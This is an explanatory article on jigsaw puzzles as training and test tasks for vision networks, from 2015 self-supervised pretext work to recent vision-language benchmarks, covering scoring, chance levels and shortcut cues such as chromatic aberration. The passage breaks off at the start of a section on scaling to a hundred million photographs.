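# Jigsaw puzzles as a test of spatial reasoning in neural networks

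## What a jigsaw puzzle asks of a neural network

In machine learning, a jigsaw puzzle is a task in which a program receives the shuffled pieces of an image and has to work out where each one belongs. People have written programs for it since 1964. Around 2015, researchers began giving it to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights tuned on examples rather than from hand-written rules. Puzzles appealed to them at the time because the training data needs no labelling by hand, since whoever shuffles the pieces already knows the answer. Since about 2024, researchers have also used puzzles to test whether models that take in both pictures and text can reason about space, and since 2025 to train such models further.

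In this literature, spatial reasoning mostly means working out how things lie relative to one another and rebuilding a whole from its fragments. A jigsaw seems to test this. It usually has one correct arrangement, a few lines of code can check the answer, and adding pieces makes it harder. But a solver can find the correct arrangement in several different ways, some of which involve hardly any spatial reasoning, so a score alone is weaker evidence of that ability than it looks.

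### The task and its forms

A jigsaw puzzle starts with an image cut into an N×N grid of N² pieces. Square pieces without tabs are called tiles. The pieces are then shuffled into a permutation, meaning one particular ordering. A 2×2 puzzle has 24 permutations and a 3×3 puzzle has 362,880. The solver sees the shuffled pieces and has to assign each one to a cell, given by its row and column. In *JigShape*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the true placement as a function p* from pieces to cells and the solver's answer as another function, p̂. The solver succeeds when p̂(i) = p*(i) for every piece i.

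*Multi-Phase Relaxation Labeling for Square Jigsaw Puzzle Solving* (Vardi, Torcinovich and colleagues, 2023) represents a puzzle's solution as a table with a row for each piece and a column for each cell. The entries are probabilities while the program is running, and at the end every row and every column should contain a single 1. *A probabilistic image jigsaw puzzle solver* (Cho, Avidan and Freeman, 2010) sets the problem up the other way round, with the pieces as candidate labels for each cell. In either setup, a program can break the rule about rows and columns by putting two pieces in one cell and leaving another empty, which is impossible for a person assembling a physical puzzle.

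The pieces are usually upright. If the solver must also find each piece's rotation, each piece has four possible orientations, and a 2×2 puzzle has 24 × 4⁴ = 6,144 possible answers instead of 24.

Many tests don't require the model to work out the whole arrangement. In *Jigsaw-Puzzles*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) from 1,100 photographs, covering most of the forms in use. In one form, the model sees a photograph with a blank region and picks the patch that fills it from four candidates. The wrong candidates are random patches in the easy version and close look-alikes in the hard one. In another, the model sees a photograph with two or four blank regions, along with the content of one, and must say which region it came from.

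Other questions are about a pair of pieces. Lyu and colleagues cut the photograph 2×2, show two of the four pieces, and ask whether they lay side by side, one above the other, or not next to each other. The six possible pairs divide evenly among these answers, so a random guess is right one time in three. In *Jigsaw-R1*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ask which direction one piece lies from the other, with two options when the image is cut into a single row or column and eight otherwise.

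Lyu and colleagues ask for the full order in two ways. In one, the model picks from four listed orders, one correct and three drawn at random from the other 23. In the other, it writes out the order itself as a list such as [2, 3, 1, 4]. Chance is 1 in 4 with the options and 1 in 24 without, but the options help by more than that difference suggests. Suppose a solver can place just one of the four pieces with certainty and must guess the rest. Writing out the order, it would be right one time in six. With options, it can rule out any order that puts the known piece in the wrong cell, as 18 of the 23 wrong orders do. Guessing among the remaining options, it would be right about 71% of the time.

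A model can fail a jigsaw puzzle for reasons unrelated to the picture. Li and colleagues show all the pieces in one image, each with a number on it, and ask for a list that matches every number to a row and a column. A model can misread a number, or it can give its answer in a format that their program cannot parse, which scores zero.

### The networks

A convolutional network applies layers of small learned filters to an image. Early layers respond to edges and textures in small areas, and later layers respond to larger shapes. A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers that also encodes its position, and combines information from all the patches at every layer. These patches need not line up with the pieces of a puzzle. A vision-language model, or VLM, joins an image network, often a vision transformer, to a language model.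 It takes images and text as input and produces text.

A network's design affects which answers it can give. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) trained a convolutional network that can only choose from a list of permutations they fixed beforehand. A VLM can write any order, including one that uses the same piece twice.

### Cues that can solve a puzzle

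People doing a jigsaw use whatever cues help, and training pushes a network to do the same. The most obvious is the seam cue, the continuity of colour, texture or lines across the border between two neighbouring pieces. A program can measure how much the strip of pixels along one side of a piece differs from the strip on the facing side of another. According to Vardi and colleagues, nearly all programs for square tiles start from such a measure. The explanations VLMs give suggest that they can work in a similar way. In one question from *VisRes Bench* (2025), a photograph of a bird has a hole in it, with the bird's grey neck to the left and green background to the right. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the correct patch and explained that it had to run from grey to green.

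Matching pieces along a seam takes careful visual comparison over a short distance but doesn't require recognizing what the picture shows. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Can Image Generators Hold a Scene Together When Space Is Broken Apart?*, call seam continuity a low-level cue and point out that matching each edge with the next can be enough to finish a puzzle. Edge matching fails in smooth regions, where every candidate looks equally good. It also weakens or fails when researchers remove a strip of the image between the pieces, leaving what they call an eroded boundary. The solver in *Solving Jigsaw Puzzles with Eroded Boundaries* (2019) handles gaps of 7% of a piece's width across most of a picture but still misplaces pieces of smooth sky and sand.

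When the gap between tiles is wide enough, only the content cue is left, meaning what a piece depicts and where such things usually lie relative to each other. For example, a dog's ear goes above its neck. In *Deepzzle*, Paumard, Picard and Tabia (2020) left 48 pixels between tiles 96 pixels wide, which makes the borders mostly useless and forces their network to rely on content. This draws on recognising objects and their parts and on knowing how the parts fit together, which is much closer to what people mean by understanding a scene. A single tile is often ambiguous, since a patch of fur could come from the back or the leg. Noroozi and Favaro argue that the ambiguity shrinks when the network handles all the tiles together, because a tile can't go in a cell that another tile fills.

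Some content gives away a cell without any comparison between pieces. Sky usually lies at the top of a photograph and grass at the bottom, so a solver that has learned how people frame their pictures can place a blue tile in the top row on sight. Noroozi and Favaro treat this as a shortcut, a cue that solves the puzzle without the ability that the puzzle was meant to teach or test, and they put it into a formula. Let Lᵢ be the place of tile i, and let Fᵢ be the features that the network computes from that tile alone. The shortcut is at work when

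p(L₁, …, L₉ | F₁, …, F₉) = p(L₁ | F₁) × … × p(L₉ | F₉),

which means that each tile's place depends on that tile only and the other eight contribute nothing.

General knowledge of layout can produce answers that look sensible but are wrong. Paumard and colleagues mixed the fragments of a printed page with fragments of a page in another language. Their network put the title at the top, the end of the text at the bottom and the left margin on the left, but it mixed French with Italian and got only one fragment right.

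Outline cues come from the shape of a piece's border. A tab has to fit a matching blank, and a solver finds the match by comparing contours, which is a geometric ability. A corner piece has two flat sides, a border piece has one, and an interior piece has none, so a solver can sort the pieces into rough positions without looking at the picture. *Solving Convex Partition Visual Jigsaw Puzzles* (2025) uses the term apictorial for puzzles that people solve by shape alone. Square tiles all have the same shape, so their geometry carries no information. Li and colleagues cut interlocking pieces in 2026 partly because the earlier VLM benchmarks they surveyed had all used rectangles.

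### Three scores and what guessing earns

Exact match is the share of puzzles with every piece placed correctly. A random arrangement achieves it with probability 1/(N²)!.

Piece accuracy is the share of pieces placed in their correct cell. A random arrangement places each piece correctly with probability 1/N², so on average it gets one piece right, whatever the size of the puzzle.

Adjacency accuracy is the share of truly neighbouring pairs that are also neighbours in the answer. An N×N grid has 2N(N−1) pairs of neighbouring cells, out of N²(N²−1)/2 pairs of cells in all. A random arrangement therefore keeps a given pair together with probability

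2N(N−1) ÷ [N²(N²−1)/2] = 4/[N(N+1)].

| Grid | Exact match by chance | Piece accuracy by chance | Adjacency accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 1 in 24 | 25% | 66.7% |
| 3×3 | 1 in 362,880 | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 4×4 | 1 in about 2 × 10¹³ | 6.25% | 20% |
| 8×8 | 1 in about 10⁸⁹ | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Older work on puzzle-solving programs uses the same three scores under other names: perfect reconstruction, direct comparison and neighbour comparison. Chance levels matter most for adjacency on small grids. On a 2×2 puzzle, random shuffling gives an adjacency accuracy of 67% on average.

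Piece accuracy and adjacency accuracy also penalize different mistakes. If every column of a perfect 4×4 solution moves one place to the right, and the last column wraps round to the front, piece accuracy falls to zero while adjacency accuracy stays at 83%. Vardi and colleagues show a large puzzle that their program assembled into an excellent-looking picture, but it sits one column off, and only 6.3% of the pieces count as correct. Adjacency accuracy can also be too high, because the definition that Li and colleagues use ignores which piece is on which side. Reversing the columns of a 4×4 picture keeps all the neighbours together, so the answer scores 100% on adjacency with no piece in its place. If a score also requires the right direction, its chance level drops to 1/[N(N+1)], a quarter of the figure in the table.

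Exact match has neither problem. On the other hand it gives the same zero to a single swapped pair and to complete confusion.

### When a perfect solver fails

All three scores compare the answer with one true arrangement, but some pictures can be correctly assembled in more than one way. Li and colleagues give the example of a 3×3 landscape with three interchangeable tiles of sky. Suppose these tiles are identical and fill the top row. A perfect solver places the other six tiles correctly but can only guess the order of the sky tiles. Only one of the 3! = 6 possible orders counts as correct, so the best possible exact match is 1/6 on average. One of the six orders puts all three sky tiles in their own cells, three put just one there, and two put none there, for an average of one tile. The best possible average piece accuracy is therefore (6 + 1)/9 = 7/9, or about 78%, and the best possible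 average adjacency accuracy is also 7/9.

Real test sets contain such tiles, mostly where overexposure has turned the sky pure white. In 2014, Son, Hays and Cooper calculated how much these tiles limit scores on a standard set of 20 puzzles with 432 pieces each. Vardi and colleagues report that the best anyone can expect is 96.7% on pieces, 96.4% on neighbours and 15 of the 20 puzzles perfect. The score for a single picture can be much lower: one of their own solutions looks flawless but gets 83.8% on pieces.

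Researchers have dealt with look-alike pieces in different ways. Lyu and colleagues excluded images with more than one valid arrangement. Li and colleagues rely on interlocking shapes to tell the pieces apart. Paumard and colleagues changed the score so that swapping two pieces doesn't count as an error if their pixels differ by less than a set threshold. On 2,000 images of museum objects and artworks, cut 3×3, this raised the share of solved puzzles from 22.1% to 24.7%. This small gain suggests that most of their network's failures were real errors, though the threshold is strict. One painting still counts as unsolved because the network swapped two pieces of cloudy sky, even though Paumard and colleagues find the result realistic.

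A wrong answer is not always a reasoning error, particularly when the test images contain a lot of blank sky.

### Teaching and testing

People have long used jigsaws for both teaching and testing. John Spilsbury made the first one in 1760 by sawing a map into countries, to help children learn geography. In the Hooper Visual Organization Test, clinicians show a patient the scattered parts of a line drawing and ask what the object is. Noroozi and Favaro mention both examples and class their own work as teaching.

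A jigsaw puzzle can serve as a pretext task, which a network solves only to learn features that are useful elsewhere. The researcher's goal is transfer rather than a high puzzle score, meaning that training on the puzzle improves performance on a different task, such as recognising objects. Identical tiles do harm here as well, because the network must make a prediction that nothing in the image supports.

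Researchers who use jigsaw puzzles to test a neural network usually do so zero-shot, without training it on the task, and treat the score as a measure of an ability it already has. The score underestimates that ability when a puzzle has identical tiles and overestimates it when the model uses shortcuts.

Shortcuts are easier to catch when the puzzle is used to teach a network than when it is used to test one. A network that has learned only to match seams will do very well on the puzzle but badly on object recognition, which the researcher was going to measure anyway. A test includes no second measurement like this, so someone has to change the puzzle, by opening a gap between the pieces or cutting off the tabs, and see how much the score drops.

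## 2015 to 2016: puzzles as free training labels

In 2015 researchers usually trained a vision network first on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs that people had sorted by hand into 1,000 categories. The network learned to name each photograph's category, and researchers then reused its weights as the starting point for tasks with far fewer examples, such as finding every car in a street photograph. This worked very well, but sorting the photographs took a lot of human labour. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, wanted to train on internet-sized collections of hundreds of billions of pictures, which were too expensive to label.

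There were other reasons to want free labels. Networks trained on human labels often learn shortcuts instead of what the labels mean. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Taught AI Shows Similarities to How the Brain Works* (2022) gives the example of a network that recognises cows by the grass around them. Efros, in *Self-Supervision for Learning from the Bottom Up*, objects to the categories themselves and thinks labels like "chair" and "city" set a system up to fail.

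Language researchers could already train networks without human labels by having them predict the words surrounding a given word, so the answers came from the text itself. Doing the same with pictures is harder, because a single kind of object can produce an enormous variety of pixels. Doersch and colleagues considered training a network to spot a patch from a different photograph, but it could do that from colour and lighting alone. They instead trained it to predict where a patch lies, since patches from one photograph share their colours and lighting.

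In the lecture *"Unsupervised" Self Supervised Deep Learning*, Hays quotes the terms of a bet between Efros and Jitendra Malik, another computer vision researcher. Malik would buy Efros one gelato if a method without extra human labels matched R-CNN by 23 September 2015. R-CNN was a leading object detector that began from ImageNet weights. Hays calls the bet "just a bit premature".

### Eight positions

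Doersch and colleagues cut a 96-pixel square patch out of a photograph, then a second patch from one of the eight positions around it. The network saw only the two patches and gave a probability to each of the eight positions. They hoped that recognising the objects would make the answer much easier. If one patch shows a cat's eye and the other the tip of its ear, the ear is probably above.

Two copies of AlexNet, the convolutional network that had transformed image recognition in 2012, process the patches separately with identical weights. Only two layers near the end receive information from both. Doersch and colleagues wanted good features for individual patches, so they designed the network to do most of the recognising before any comparison.

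The task was hard. The network got 38.4% right on photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection for testing object recognition. Chance is 12.5%, and people score about the same as the network. Doersch and colleagues suspected that many patches, such as stretches of background, were impossible to place. But when they took patches only from inside large, clearly visible objects, accuracy barely rose, to 39.2%, though it reached 45.6% for cars. The network was apparently using the layout of whole scenes about as much as the arrangement of parts within an object.

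They had expected the network to use cues at the patch edges, so they left a gap of 48 pixels between patches, half a patch's width. A long straight line can still run across this gap and show how two patches line up, so they also shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels in each direction.

### The colour fringes

These precautions were not enough. When Doersch and colleagues looked up which patches the network treated as similar, some matched patches from the same position in other photographs, regardless of what they showed. The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens focuses different wavelengths of light slightly differently, so the colour channels of a photograph don't quite line up. *Dissecting Image Crops* (2020) distinguishes a shift along the axis of the lens from a sideways shift between the channels. In some cameras, the sideways shift makes the green channel slightly smaller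 than the red and blue ones, which leaves thin green and magenta fringes along edges. This shift points towards or away from the centre of the image and grows with distance from it, so a single patch can reveal its position relative to the lens. A network that can locate both patches this way can work out their relative position without understanding the scene.

To check this, they trained a network to predict the coordinates of a single patch. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best tenth overstates the network's accuracy. But after they removed the green and magenta differences, the error on the best tenth rose to 0.321, so colour seems to account for more than half of the advantage.

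The colour removal is a small piece of linear algebra. Write a = [−1, 2, −1] for the direction in red-green-blue space that runs from magenta to green. Multiplying each pixel by

B = I − aᵀa / (aaᵀ)

subtracts whatever part of its colour lies along that direction. Pure green (0, 1, 0) becomes the grey (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and magenta becomes a lighter grey, while differences between red and blue survive. The change is almost invisible to a person. Doersch and colleagues also tried a cruder fix, keeping one colour channel of each patch at random and replacing the other two with noise. The two fixes led to nearly the same results in object detection.

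### Nine tiles at once

Two patches sometimes don't contain enough information to show how they were arranged, so Noroozi and Favaro gave the network all nine tiles of a 3×3 puzzle. They scale a photograph until one side measures 256 pixels, crop a random 225-pixel square, and divide it into nine 75-pixel cells. They take a 64-pixel tile from a random position in each cell, which leaves a gap between neighbouring tiles of 11 pixels on average, ranging from 0 to 22. They then shuffle the tiles using a permutation from a fixed list of at most 1,000, and the network must predict which permutation they used.

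Their first idea was to stack the nine colour tiles into one input with 27 channels. This failed because the network compared textures across tiles from the first layer on and could solve the puzzles without recognising anything. So they built the context-free network, which has nine copies of AlexNet's early layers, all with the same weights. Each copy processes one tile and turns it into 512 numbers. Only the last layers compare the nine sets of numbers.

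The restriction barely reduced accuracy. When trained on ImageNet labels, the context-free network classified 57.1% of images correctly, compared with 57.4% for AlexNet, and it used 27.5 million weights instead of 61 million. Training on puzzles took two and a half days on one GPU, compared with four weeks for Doersch and colleagues' method.

Noroozi and Favaro write the network's output as a probability. Let S be the permutation, Aᵢ the pixels of tile i, and Fᵢ the features computed from them. Then

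p(S | A₁, …, A₉) = p(S | F₁, …, F₉) × p(F₁ | A₁) × … × p(F₉ | A₉).

The last nine factors each involve one tile, and only the first covers how the tiles are arranged. If the first factor also splits into one term per tile, the network risks learning the absolute-position shortcut, because the features then need to encode only a position.

This could easily happen if each photograph always came with the same shuffle, because the network could memorise which slot each tile sat in. Noroozi and Favaro therefore used each photograph about 69 times on average, reshuffling the tiles each time so that the same tile turned up in many different slots. This produced about 90 million puzzles.

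That prevents memorising, but it seems to leave another shortcut. However the tiles are shuffled, a network can still guess each tile's original cell from content such as sky or grass, then work out the permutation from the nine guesses. Colour fringes from chromatic aberration also help it guess the cell. To counter the fringes, Noroozi and Favaro crop the central square of the photograph, mix greyscale images in with the colour ones, and shift the colour channels of each tile against each other by up to 2 pixels. There is no remedy for content cues such as sky, and it is hard to see what one would look like, since knowing where sky belongs is also part of understanding a scene.

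### Did the features transfer?

Noroozi and Favaro tested transfer on PASCAL VOC classification, detection and segmentation. They copied the puzzle network's convolutional layers into a standard AlexNet, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained the network further on labelled images. Classification requires identifying which of 20 kinds of object a photograph contains, detection also requires a box around each one, and segmentation requires a category for every pixel. Classification and detection are scored by mean average precision, which is high when a system ranks its correct answers above its mistakes.

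Most of the comparison figures come from *Context Encoders* (2016), which trained a network to fill in regions cut out of photographs, another way to get free labels. The table also includes Wang and Gupta's network, trained on patches that a program tracked through videos, and a rescaled version of the weights from Doersch and colleagues.

| Starting weights | Training time | Classification | Detection | Segmentation |
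|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | under a minute | 53.3% | 43.4% | 19.8% |
| Wang and Gupta: patches followed through video | 1 week | 58.4% | 44.0% | – |
| *Context Encoders*: filling in missing regions | 14 hours | 56.5% | 44.5% | 29.7% |
| Doersch and colleagues: eight positions | 4 weeks | 55.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Doersch and colleagues, rescaled | 4 weeks | 65.3% | 51.1% | – |
| Noroozi and Favaro: 3×3 puzzles | 2.5 days | 67.6% | 53.2% | 37.6% |
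| ImageNet labels | 3 days | 78.2% | 56.8% | 48.0% |

The puzzle network performed best among the methods without labels on all three tasks. On detection, it closed almost three quarters of the performance gap between starting from random weights and pretraining with ImageNet labels, and on classification it closed a bit over half.

The puzzle network's lead over its rivals was smaller than Noroozi and Favaro's table suggests, because the table leaves out a rescaled version of Doersch and colleagues' network. *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) had shown that this network's weights were badly scaled for further training, with some layers changing much faster than others. Multiplying each layer by a constant, and undoing it in the next layer, leaves the network's output the same but makes the layers learn at more similar rates. This alone raised classification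 by 10 points and detection by 4.5, which cuts the puzzle network's lead to about 2 points on each. The same paper reports 62.8% on classification and 47.4% on detection for a greyscale version of Wang and Gupta's network, also better than the figures in the table. Noroozi and Favaro also tested detection at several image scales, whereas the rescaled network was tested at only one, so part of the remaining 2-point lead on detection may not come from the puzzle.

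*Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks* uses no pretext task. It sets a network's initial weights by grouping small pieces of images into clusters, which takes 54 seconds. The network scored 56.6% on classification and 45.6% on detection, about as well as most of the methods that trained on a pretext task.

None of these three tasks requires much knowledge of geometry. Doersch and colleagues also tested one that does, estimating which way each visible surface in an indoor photograph faces. The average error was 33.2 degrees starting from their patch-position weights, 33.3 from ImageNet weights and 38.6 from scratch. They suggest that training a network to name objects does little to make it learn their geometry. I would expect pretraining on position to help most on a test like this, but unfortunately Noroozi and Favaro did not run it.

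In a second test, Noroozi and Favaro measured how deep into the puzzle network the useful features go by freezing its first few layers and retraining the rest on ImageNet with labels. With four convolutional layers frozen, accuracy was 45.3%, about the same as the 45.6% Doersch and colleagues reached. With all five frozen, it fell to 34.6%, so the fifth layer had already specialised in puzzles. An AlexNet trained on labels throughout reached 57.4%.

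Noroozi and Favaro then ran the test in reverse, freezing the early layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet labels and retraining the rest to solve puzzles. It solved 83% of the puzzles with four layers frozen and 74% with all five frozen, compared with 88% for the best network in this setting. They conclude that recognising objects and solving puzzles are related. That is probably right, but they report no control with frozen random layers, and some of the 83% may come from edge and texture detectors that any decent vision network has.

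### Higher puzzle scores, worse features

The most useful experiments in Noroozi and Favaro's work tested their three protections against shortcuts: the gap between tiles, the shifted colour channels, and normalisation, which gives every tile the same contrast and average brightness. They removed one protection at a time and measured how often the network picked the right permutation and how well its features then worked for detection.

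| Training set-up | Puzzle accuracy | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| All three protections | 88% | 52.6% |
| No shifted colour channels | 89% | 51.1% |
| No normalisation | 90% | 43.5% |
| No gap between tiles | 98% | 47.7% |

Every removal made the network better at puzzles and worse at detection. Without the gap between tiles, puzzle errors fell from 12% to 2%, while detection lost almost 5 points, because the network matched the edges of neighbouring tiles. It processed each tile separately until the last layers, but this did not prevent edge matching, since a tile's features can describe what lies along its border and the last layers can compare these descriptions.

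Dropping normalisation did the most harm to detection, which fell by 9 points to 43.5%, practically what random weights achieve. Neighbouring tiles tend to have similar brightness and contrast, so these two values go a long way towards ordering the tiles. Without normalisation, the network solved nine puzzles in ten but had learned next to nothing useful for detecting objects. Puzzle accuracy rose by only 2 points, a smaller change than removing the gap caused, so puzzle scores alone would not have revealed which omission did more harm.

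Noroozi and Favaro give two different sizes for the gap. The 75-pixel cells described above leave 11 pixels on average, but in the section on these experiments they cut the tiles from 85-pixel cells, which leaves 21. They only compare having a gap with having none, so it is not clear how much the result depends on the gap's size.

### Which permutations to use

The other experiment concerns the list of permutations. Noroozi and Favaro measure the difference between two permutations by their Hamming distance, the number of cells in which they hold different tiles. The distance between two different permutations ranges from 2, when two tiles are swapped, to 9. If two permutations on the list differ by one swap and the swapped tiles look alike, no network can determine which permutation is correct.

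They built the list greedily, starting with a random permutation. At each step, they added the unchosen permutation with the largest total distance to those already on the list, until the list was long enough. For comparison, they also made lists of 1,000 permutations with smaller distances, and short lists by deleting permutations that were too close to others.

| Permutations | Puzzle accuracy | Detection | Average distance | Minimum distance |
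|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71% | 53.2% | 8.00 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 51.3% | 6.35 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 54% | 50.2% | 3.99 | 2 |
| 100 | 88% | 52.6% | 8.08 | 2 |
| 71 | 92% | 52.8% | 8.07 | 5 |
| 35 | 94% | 52.6% | 8.13 | 6 |
| 10 | 97% | 49.2% | 8.57 | 7 |
| 6 | 99% | 49.7% | 9 | 9 |

The easiest list, with six permutations, gives 99% on the puzzle and 49.7% on detection. The list that transfers best, with 1,000 permutations, gives 71% and 53.2%. Guessing explains part of the difference in puzzle accuracy, since it scores 17% with six permutations and 0.1% with 1,000. The short list is also easier because its six permutations differ from one another in every cell, so a network can identify the permutation by working out where one tile came from. With 1,000 permutations, placing one tile leaves about 111 candidates, and the network has to place around four tiles before only one candidate is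 left.

A low puzzle score doesn't indicate good features either. Across the three lists of 1,000, as the permutations become more similar, the puzzle score falls from 71% to 62% to 54%, and the detection score falls from 53.2% to 51.3% to 50.2%. The puzzle gets harder because more of the examples can't be solved from the picture, and a network learns nothing from those. Noroozi and Favaro write that "a good self-supervised task is neither simple nor ambiguous."

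Detection scores stay between 52.4% and 52.8% for lists of 35 to 100 permutations, although puzzle accuracy varies from 88% to 94%. Noroozi and Favaro give one number per setting and no measure of spread, so differences of a few tenths probably mean nothing. Even going from 100 to 1,000 permutations raises detection by only 0.6 points. Later work tried much longer lists.

The greedy search itself may matter less than it seems. In any one cell, the nine tiles have to share the N permutations, and the average distance is largest when each tile gets an equal share. Two permutations then agree on (N − 9)/(N − 1) cells on average, so the average distance can't exceed

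9 − (N − 9)/(N − 1) = 8N/(N − 1),

which is 8.008 for a list of 1,000. The greedy list is practically at this ceiling, so each tile visits each cell about equally often, and that is what Noroozi and Favaro want in order to stop the network memorising positions. But 1,000 permutations drawn at random would also average about 8, since two random permutations agree on one cell on average. Noroozi and Favaro describe their middle list, with its average of 6.35, as the product of uniform sampling, which can't be right if they sampled from all 362,880. The safer reading of the experiment is that crowded lists hurt. It doesn't show that greedy lists beat random ones.

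### Shortcuts that the fixes missed

Doersch and colleagues found the colour fringes more or less by accident, so other shortcuts may have gone unnoticed. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, looked for them with a second network, called a lens. The lens is trained to make small changes to each image that make the pretext task harder while keeping the image close to the original. The features it changes are likely to be cues the first network relied on.

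Minderer and colleagues applied the lens to four pretext tasks, with the usual hand-made protections in place, and then trained a simple classifier on the frozen features. ImageNet accuracy rose on all four tasks. It rose most on the jigsaw, from 37.2% to 40.9%, and went from 40.2% to 42.1% on the task with eight positions. On the eight-position task, the lens mostly altered colour fringes along sharp edges. On the jigsaw, it made diffuse colour changes towards the borders of the image, which the researchers take as a sign that the network was still matching colours across neighbouring tiles despite the protections.

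Noroozi and Favaro, with a third author, ran into chromatic aberration again in *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017), which trained a network to make the counts of visual features in an image's tiles add up to the count in the whole image. Training on greyscale images two thirds of the time reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Training only on greyscale images made transfer worse, because colour is useful for recognising things.

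Networks that were never trained on puzzles also pick up traces of the camera. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the frozen features of 47 networks. Even with 95% of each photograph masked, the classifiers identified the camera's manufacturer more often than chance. Accuracy exceeded 20% for every network trained to match images with text, where chance is 11%.

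Newer networks can also be better at solving puzzles yet worse at recognizing objects. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Perceive "Where"*, reused the format of nine tiles and 1,000 permutations to test frozen vision transformers. Among them were MAE, which had learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and MoCo v3, which had learned to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. MAE picked the right permutation more often, 78.0% to 69.9%, but was much worse at naming objects, 44.6% to 61.1%. MAE was also the larger network, which may explain some of its lead on puzzles. Shen and colleagues then retrained both networks with an added task, predicting the relative position and size of two views of an image. MAE rose to 98.6% on puzzles and 52.6% on recognition, and MoCo v3 rose to 90.2% and 66.1%.

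## 2017 to 2023: larger puzzles, stronger rivals and a supporting role

By 2018 puzzles were no longer the best way to pretrain a network without labels. *Iterative Reorganization with Weak Spatial Constraints* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2018) lists AlexNet's PASCAL VOC scores from different starting weights. Pretraining on Noroozi and Favaro's puzzles gave 67.7% on classification and 53.2% on detection. Pretraining the network to recognise which of four ways a photograph had been rotated gave 73.0% and 54.4%, and having it repeatedly sort photographs into its own clusters gave 73.7% and 55.4%. Neither rival task requires the network to work out how the parts of a picture fit together.

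The 3×3 puzzle with 1,000 permutations may have been too easy, or too small for the networks of the time, so several groups tried bigger puzzles, more photographs and better networks.

### Solving without a list

Wei and colleagues object to the fixed list of permutations for two reasons. During training, every wrong permutation counts as equally wrong, even one that differs from the correct one by a single swap. The last layer also needs its own weights for each permutation, so it grows with the list.

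Their network has no list. It scores single tiles and pairs of tiles, and a search program then looks for the arrangement that fits the scores best. For an arrangement that puts tile i in cell cᵢ, the cost is

S(c) = Σᵢ −ln U(i, cᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ −ln V(i, j, r(cᵢ, cⱼ)).

U(i, cᵢ) is the probability that tile i belongs in cell cᵢ. V(i, j, r) is the probability that tiles i and j stand in relation r, which is one of eight directions or "not adjacent". Arrangements with a lower cost are more likely. If D numbers describe the nine tiles, computing these probabilities takes 90D weights, compared with 1,000D for choosing from a list of 1,000 permutations.

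Checking all 362,880 arrangements for each puzzle would take too long, so the program first ignores the pairs and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one assignment of tiles to cells. It then tries arrangements that differ from this one in only a few tiles and keeps the best. It moves the tiles into that arrangement and scores them again, for up to 20 rounds. Repeating helps because U depends on the order in which the tiles arrive, and because the network trains on many nearly finished puzzles. Stopping after 1, 5 or 10 rounds worsened both the puzzle score and transfer.

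| AlexNet set-up | Puzzles solved | Classification | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, tile scores only | 32.2% | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| 3×3, tile scores, random mirroring | 3.4% | 68.1% | 51.9% |
| 3×3, tile and pair scores, random mirroring | 3.8% | 68.3% | 52.5% |
| 2×2, tile and pair scores, random mirroring | 74.5% | 64.2% | 49.1% |

Random mirroring flips each training tile left to right with a probability of one half. It cut the puzzle score by a factor of nine but slightly improved transfer. Wei and colleagues explain that it stops the network from following pixels across tile borders.

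Ambiguity alone could account for most of the drop. A photograph and its mirror image are about equally likely, so once any tile may have been flipped, the network can't learn whether a tile comes from the left or the right column. A perfect solver could still keep the three rows consistent with one another and be right half the time, but a solver that guesses separately for each row would get only one in eight of the puzzles it could otherwise solve. A score of 32.2% would then fall to 4.0%, close to the 3.4% that Wei and colleagues measured. For ResNet-50, a newer and much deeper network, the same calculation predicts 5.9%, and the measured score was 4.9%. So the low score doesn't mean that the network forgot how pictures are laid out. When it only had to choose among Noroozi and Favaro's 1,000 permutations, the version with pair scores was right 60.2% of the time.

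Wei and colleagues also trained with 1%, 10% and all of the possible permutations, and transfer was best with the full set. Noroozi and Favaro had found that lists with many similar permutations hurt performance, and attributed this to the ambiguity. The two results are compatible if the harm comes from all-or-nothing scoring, because in Wei and colleagues' method, swapping two similar tiles affects only the scores that involve those tiles.

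In transfer tests with AlexNet, the new method beat the fixed list by 0.6 points on classification but lost by 0.7 on detection. Its advantage was larger when Wei and colleagues froze the features and trained only a simple classifier on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs. It scored 29.1%, against 20.8% for Noroozi and Favaro's network and 18.7% for random weights.

Dropping the list also made three-dimensional puzzles possible. Wei and colleagues cut CT scans into 3×3×3 grids of blocks, which have about 10²⁸ arrangements. They then trained the network to outline the pancreas and measured the overlap between its outline and the true one. With a tenth of the labelled training scans, about six, pretraining on puzzles from a different set of scans raised the overlap from 65.5% to 72.2%. With all 62 scans, it rose from 81.0% to 82.3%, a small difference for a test on 20 scans. Labelled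 scans are scarce in medicine, so labels that need no human annotation are more useful there than in ordinary photography.

### A hundred million photographs

Most early self-supervised work used only ImageNet's photographs, far fewer than the internet-sized collections that Doersch and colleagues had in mind. Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained on up to 100 million unlabelled photographs. They also compared AlexNet with ResNet-50 and used lists of 100 to 10,000 permutations. To measure transfer, they froze the features and trained simple classifiers on PASCAL VOC.

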